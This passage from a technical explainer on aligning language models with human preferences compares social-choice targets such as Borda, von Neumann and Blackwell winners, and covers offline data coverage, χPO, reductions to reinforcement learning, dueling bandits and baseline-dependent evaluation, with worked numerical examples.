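Proportionality doesn't maximise the number of people who get their favourite answer either. In the three-group example, a random user gets their favourite with probability 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 34.5%, compared with 40% if the policy always answered A. The case for the proportional policy is that every group gets its favourite some of the time, which matters more over many conversations than in a single answer.

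A compromise can also be the worse choice. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second swaps the values for long and short. The third values a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Medium summaries are preferred to each alternative only 50.3% of the time, but that is enough for standard training to favour them. Their average value is 1, whereas giving each length a third of the time has an average value of 1.22.

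Whether to serve favourites or a compromise therefore depends on how strongly people feel, which a ranking doesn't record. If the system can learn which group a user belongs to, it can often avoid the choice by using a separate policy for each group. Separate policies don't resolve cases where the answer affects other people, or where accuracy and safety should override a group's preference.

### Comparing one criterion at a time

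People can also disagree because they weigh criteria differently. In *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021) suggest asking people to compare options on each criterion separately. Each comparison is then labeled with its criterion, so developers don't have to infer it.

The Blackwell winner is named after David Blackwell, who studied games with several payoffs. A developer chooses a target set of acceptable combinations of win rates across the criteria. For example, a self-driving car might have to win at least 40% of comparisons on comfort and at least 40% on speed. The Blackwell winner is the policy whose win rates stay as close as possible to this set against its toughest opponent. With one criterion and a target of at least 50%, it is the von Neumann winner.

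Suppose 80% of people find car A more comfortable than car B, and 80% find B faster. The target is a win rate of at least 40% on both criteria, and we measure distance from it by the larger shortfall. Always using A wins only 20% on speed against B, a shortfall of 20 points. Using each car half the time wins 35% on comfort against A and 35% on speed against B, so the shortfall is only 5 points. This even mix is the Blackwell winner because no other mix has a smaller worst-case shortfall.

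A weighted average of the criteria can't single out this mix. If comfort gets more weight than speed, A wins outright, and if speed gets more weight, B does. With equal weights, all mixes of A and B tie.

To find the winner from data, the algorithm estimates each win rate on each criterion from the share of comparisons won, then minimises the worst-case distance. If the target set is convex, this is a convex problem that standard methods can solve. For d options, k criteria and an error of ε, the number of comparisons needed grows like d²k/ε², which is close to the best possible. With five options, five criteria and an error of 0.1, this gives 12,500 comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms.

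Bhatia and colleagues tested the idea with five simulated driving policies, A to E. Fifty people compared every pair on aggressiveness, predictability, speed, conservativeness and collision risk, and said which they would rather ride with. Policy C won overall and under all nine weightings of the criteria that the researchers tried. The two target sets they had fixed in advance led to two mixed policies, R1 and R2. R2 was mostly E (65%) and C (31%), and switched between policies during a drive.

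In a second round with 41 people, 66% preferred R2 to C (one-sided p = 0.03), but 71% preferred C to R1. Because the researchers tested two mixtures, a correction for multiple tests would raise the p-value to about 0.06. The result is suggestive, and it also shows that the outcome depends heavily on the target set, which someone still has to choose.

If R2's advantage is real, it conflicts with Nash learning's assumption that the win rate of a mixture is the average of the win rates of its parts. A passenger experiences the whole drive and can value a balance between comfort and speed. A person who reads one response sees only one part of the mixture, so the assumption is safer in that case. The assumption could fail in a long conversation, where a user might prefer a mix of brief and detailed replies to either style throughout.

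## Building a learning algorithm for a chosen target

A developer who wants to train towards one of these targets has several decisions to make before and after training. One workable order is:

1. Decide whose preferences count and which responses count as alternatives.
2. Collect comparisons that can identify the candidate targets.
3. Compare choice models on pairs they haven't seen.
4. Choose a target.
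5. Define its regret, which measures how far a policy falls short of it.
6. Train the policy to reduce that regret.
7. Evaluate the policy on fresh comparisons with several opponents.

### The population and the data

The preference function averages over annotators, so recruiting different people changes it, and some targets are more sensitive to this than others. Pásztor and colleagues solve the three-group example for any group sizes. If the groups have shares w₁, w₂ and w₃, all below one half, the von Neumann winner gives A with probability 1 − 2w₃, B with 1 − 2w₁ and C with 1 − 2w₂. The Stackelberg leader gives the largest group's favourite. If the shares shift from 40%, 35% and 25% to 36%, 39% and 25%, the Stackelberg leader switches from A to B, while the von Neumann winner moves only eight percentage points of probability from C to B.

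Developers should therefore first choose the population, such as current users or everyone the answers affect, and then weight the labels to match it. Otherwise, an annotator who supplies ten times as many labels as another has ten times the influence.

The dataset should include repeated labels on some pairs to measure majorities, labels on all three pairs within some sets of three responses to reveal cycles, and annotator identities for proportional targets. Detecting a 60% majority takes about 150 labels, so a developer might collect this richer data only for a random sample of prompts.

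Chawla and colleagues varied the order of the two options and the wording of their questions to language models. They also labeled the options with randomly drawn letters, so that a bias toward the letter A wouldn't look like a preference for one item. Comparing every pair of 50 items in two orders and four wordings takes 9,800 prompts before any repetition, which is manageable with a model but expensive with people.

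### Testing choice models on unseen pairs

Held-out data should consist of pairs that don't appear in the training set, not just extra labels on training pairs. In the three-group example, a Bradley–Terry model trained only on A–B and B–C fits those pairs perfectly, but its average loss on A–C labels is 1.20, compared with 0.69 for always predicting 50%.

A model that can represent cycles won't necessarily do better, because it has to infer the missing preference from the text and from other prompts. If Bradley–Terry predicts the third pair of each triple as well as the flexible models do, there is good reason to keep it, because it needs much less data to find a good policy.

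### Choosing between the targets

The table compares four policies on the three-group example. The worst case is the lowest win rate against any single response.

| Policy | Worst-case win rate | People who get their first choice | Borda average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B (Borda winner) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Always A (Stackelberg leader) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.525 |
| Proportional (A 40%, B 35%, C 25%) | 0.47 | 0.345 | 0.509 |
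| von Neumann winner (A 50%, B 20%, C 30%) | 0.50 | 0.345 | 0.50 |

The von Neumann winner has the highest worst-case win rate but the lowest Borda average. Each response's lowest win rate here happens to equal the share of people who rank it first, so the first-choice column also gives each policy's win rate against an opponent that sees the answer before replying.

The proportional policy gives every group its full share, and its worst case is within three points of the best possible. That gap can be much larger when groups with different favourites share a second choice.

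### Regret for each target

Let B(y) be the Borda average of response y, and w(y) its lowest win rate against any other response. The gap of a policy π is then:

| Target | Gap | Always A | von Neumann policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner c | p(c≻π) − ½ | Undefined | Undefined |
| Borda winner | highest B(y) − average B(y) under π | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| von Neumann winner | 1 − 2 × lowest p(π≻y) | 0.20 | 0 |
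| Stackelberg leader | highest w(y) − average w(y) under π | 0 | 0.055 |

The von Neumann row gives the duality gap. A Stackelberg follower's gap is the best reply's win rate minus the win rate of the follower's replies, averaged over the leader's answers.

These gaps measure a finished policy. For an algorithm that chooses its own comparisons, the usual Condorcet or Borda regret adds up the average gap of the two responses over all rounds. Dudík and colleagues define a version for the von Neumann winner that doesn't need a best response. After T rounds with pairs (aₜ, bₜ), and for a single prompt, it is

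regret = max over y of Σ [p(y≻aₜ) + p(y≻bₜ) − 1]

A learner that always compares A with itself adds 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 per round, because C beats A 60% of the time. If the learner draws both responses from the von Neumann winner, the average per round approaches zero.

### What a fixed dataset can identify

Developers often have to work with existing comparisons. If one reward function explains the labels, the data only need to cover the responses of some good policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes how pessimism makes this possible, and recommends choosing the option with the highest lower confidence bound, not the highest estimate. If one response scores 0.9 ± 0.5 and another 0.7 ± 0.1, a pessimistic learner picks the second, because its lower bound is 0.6 and the first response's is 0.4.

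The usual KL penalty is not pessimistic enough to guarantee this, according to *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024). With rewards between 0 and R and a penalty weight of β, a response's probability can grow by a factor of about exp(R/β). The paper's method, χPO, adds a chi-squared penalty that limits the factor to roughly 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are about 22,000 and 11.

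In a summarisation experiment with a small model and GPT-4o as judge, χPO outperformed DPO mainly when training went too far. With standard settings, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons with a baseline and DPO won 55.8%. With a tenth of the penalty and four passes through the data, χPO won 51.6% and DPO won 0.5%.

Pessimism can't solve the problem for general preferences. Suppose a dataset contains only two responses, X and Y, which split annotators evenly. A third response, Z, never appears. There are two possibilities:

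- X beats Z 75% of the time, and Z always beats Y.
- Y beats Z 75% of the time, and Z always beats X.

X is a von Neumann winner in the first case and Y in the second, so the data cover a winner's responses in both cases. But the labels look the same in both, and someone who guesses X may lose every comparison with Z. Giving each response a third of the time guarantees a 41.7% win rate in either case, and no policy can guarantee more. This problem does not arise under Bradley–Terry, because X and Y would have equal scores and do equally well against Z.

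*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* proves that such cases exist however many labels the dataset contains. It constructs two indistinguishable cases, and in one of them the best reply to the learned policy wins at least 53% of the time on average. *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration* (2022) had already given a similar counterexample for games in general, but its example lacks the symmetry that preferences have.

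The missing information is how the winner does against the alternatives. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (2022) proves that, in the worst case, a dataset must cover the equilibrium against every change that one player could make, and that this is also sufficient. For a finite list of responses and no assumptions about how preferences fit together, the requirements for confirming each target are:

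| Target | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | The winner against every alternative |
| Borda winner | Every candidate against opponents drawn from the chosen source |
| von Neumann winner | Every response in the winning mix against every alternative |
| Stackelberg leader | The leader against every alternative, and every other candidate against a reply that holds it to a lower win rate |

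In the five-voter example, comparing blue with red and with green is enough to confirm that blue is the Condorcet winner. In the three-group example, finding the von Neumann winner requires comparing all three pairs, because the winning mix contains every response.

A developer can't check most of these conditions in advance, because they refer to a winner the developer has yet to learn from the data. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) calls the game-theoretic version circular for this reason. Covering every pair would avoid the circularity, but *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) notes that this is rarely possible in practice.

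Full coverage of the winner's opponents is not always necessary. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) shows that covering the equilibrium and the reply that looks strongest when the learner estimates every reply optimistically can be enough. A version of χPO for general preferences, which trains by self-play against a learned preference model, also works under a weaker condition than full coverage. *REBEL* (2024) conjectures that dropping the reward assumption requires some extra coverage, and the example with X, Y and Z supports this.

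No dataset covers everything a language model could write, so in practice the guarantee can only hold against a limited set of opponents, such as responses the reference model would plausibly produce.

### Reducing the problem to standard reinforcement learning

When a fixed dataset isn't enough, the algorithm has to request new comparisons. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) shows that such an algorithm can be built mostly from existing reinforcement learning algorithms.

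Their first reduction assumes that a reward function drives preferences through a known curve, such as the logistic function. An interface sits between the annotators and an ordinary learning algorithm. It keeps a set of reward functions that fit the labels so far, along with one fixed run of behaviour for comparison. When the algorithm needs the reward for a new run, the interface does one of two things:

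- If all the remaining reward functions roughly agree on how much better the new run is than the fixed one, it returns that difference.
- Otherwise, it asks annotators to compare the two runs several times and converts the win rate into a reward. It then discards reward functions that don't fit.

The algorithm needs no more practice runs than it would with true rewards, and the number of human comparisons depends on how complicated the reward function is, not on how long training lasts. But the bound on comparisons contains the factor 1/α², where α is the curve's smallest slope over the possible reward differences. If the rewards of two runs can differ by up to five points, the logistic curve's smallest slope is 0.0066, so the factor is about 23,000.

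The designer also has to know the curve that relates preference percentages to differences in value. Suppose a gamble has a 55% chance of a good outcome, which 73% of people prefer to a safe option, and a 45% chance of a bad outcome, which 82% consider worse than the safe option. Under the logistic function, the outcomes are worth about +1 and −1.5 relative to the safe option, so the gamble loses on average. If 82% corresponded to a difference of only 1.1 points and the good outcome were still worth +1, the gamble would be worth taking.

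The second reduction drops the reward function and targets the von Neumann winner. Wang and colleagues give each of two players control of a separate copy of the environment, which the other player can't see. At the end, the first player's payoff is the probability that annotators prefer its run, and the second player's is one minus that probability. This is a Markov game, a game played over a series of states, and both players' equilibrium policies are von Neumann winners of the original problem.

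If annotators judge only the final state, each player can treat the other as part of an environment whose rewards keep changing. If an existing algorithm for such environments has regret of at most β√K over K episodes, then 16β²/ε² episodes are enough for a duality gap of ε. With β = 1 and a gap of 0.1, that is 1,600 episodes with one new comparison each, but β grows with the size of the problem. A finished chatbot response can count as a final state, but there are so many possible responses that guarantees requiring a small list of states don't apply. Methods such as Nash-MD therefore approximate the equilibrium with neural networks and a learned preference model.

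The two reductions can lead to different policies even when a reward function explains every label. Suppose a safe policy always scores 0, and a risky one scores +2 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. The risky policy averages −0.8, so standard reinforcement learning picks the safe one. But under Bradley–Terry the risky policy wins 53% of comparisons with the safe one, which makes it the von Neumann winner. Wang and colleagues note that the two targets coincide when actions have predictable results.

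### Learning while preferences or situations change

A Borda learner has to make some comparisons between random pairs, because a Borda average includes opponents that a good policy would avoid. If it makes N random comparisons, they add regret proportional to N. Errors in its estimates add about 1/√N per round, or T/√N over T rounds. The total is smallest when N is of order T^(2/3), which is why Borda regret grows like T^(2/3).

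Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2026), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, extend this to tasks in which the pair on display affects what happens next. For example, a recommendation page shows a user two items, and what the user sees influences their next request. With H steps per episode, S states, K options and T episodes, the lowest achievable regret grows like

(H³SK)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

once T is large enough. For 10 steps, 100 states, 10 options and a million episodes, this is about a million, ignoring constants and logarithms, where the largest possible loss is ten million. If the pairs didn't affect later states, the figure would be about half as large.

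Their algorithm makes a random comparison with a fixed probability at every state it visits. One random comparison gives an unbiased but very noisy estimate of every option's Borda score. The algorithm has to choose both options in a pair together, because choosing them separately could lead to different states. For example, a policy that shows two copies of item 1 or two copies of item 2 with equal probability never shows item 1 with item 2, but separate draws would do so half the time.

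Preferences can also shift while an algorithm is learning. Akash and colleagues developed two methods for settings where a user sees several options at once and picks one. Both work whether the labels come from a fixed preference matrix or from one that changes arbitrarily, and neither requires knowing in advance which is the case.

MetaDueling, the Condorcet method, fills all the places with copies of two options and passes the result to an existing dueling bandit algorithm. With four places and two copies of each option, an option preferred 65% of the time wins only 60% of the time, because some contests are between copies of the same option, but the order of the options stays the same. Ignoring constants, the regret bounds for the five voters over a million rounds are about 280 with fixed preferences and 1,700 with changing ones (provided blue stays the Condorcet winner).

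SA-MiDEX, the Borda method, starts by assuming fixed preferences and eliminates options that fall behind. If the results drift more than chance would explain, it switches permanently to a more cautious strategy. Both methods need a fixed list of options, so they are better suited to choosing among several finished models in a live product than to training a model.

### Evaluation when preferences cycle

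Developers often report a model's win rate against a single baseline. In the three-group example, the choice of baseline determines which policy looks best:

| Baseline | Always A | Always B | Always C | von Neumann winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each policy that always gives one response ranks first against one baseline and last against another. The von Neumann winner never ranks first, so this kind of test would make it look mediocre, even though it is the only policy here that no baseline beats.

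Rankings can depend on the baseline even without a cycle. With green as the baseline, red ranks above blue because all five voters prefer red to green and only three prefer blue to green, yet blue beats red directly. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in AlpacaEval, where changing the baseline changed the ranking of 20 models judged by GPT-4-Turbo. The judge's choices formed cycles on 4% to 8% of individual prompts, depending on which three models it compared, but the overall win rates contained no majority cycle.

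As a remedy, Xu and colleagues compare every model with every other and fit Bradley–Terry scores to the results. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 95.0% to 96.4%. But when every pair is compared equally often, these scores rank models by Borda average, so the ranking still depends on which models take part. To save computation, they also propose matching each new model mainly with others of similar strength, which reduces the number of opponents from 19 to five in a pool of 20.

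Developers should publish the full matrix of win rates along with each policy's worst-case win rate. The lowest observed win rate usually underestimates the worst case, because the observed rates are noisy. If a policy has a true win rate of 50% against each of 20 opponents and plays 100 comparisons against each, its lowest observed win rate will average about 41%. A developer can avoid this bias by using half of the comparisons to find the toughest opponent and the other half to estimate the win rate against it.

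An opponent outside the list may be stronger than any on it. To look for one, a developer can freeze the finished policy and train a second policy to beat it. Because the first policy stays fixed, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. If the second policy wins 58% of fresh comparisons judged by people, the first has a duality gap of at least about 0.16, allowing for sampling error. If the second policy doesn't win, a stronger opponent may still exist that training did not find.
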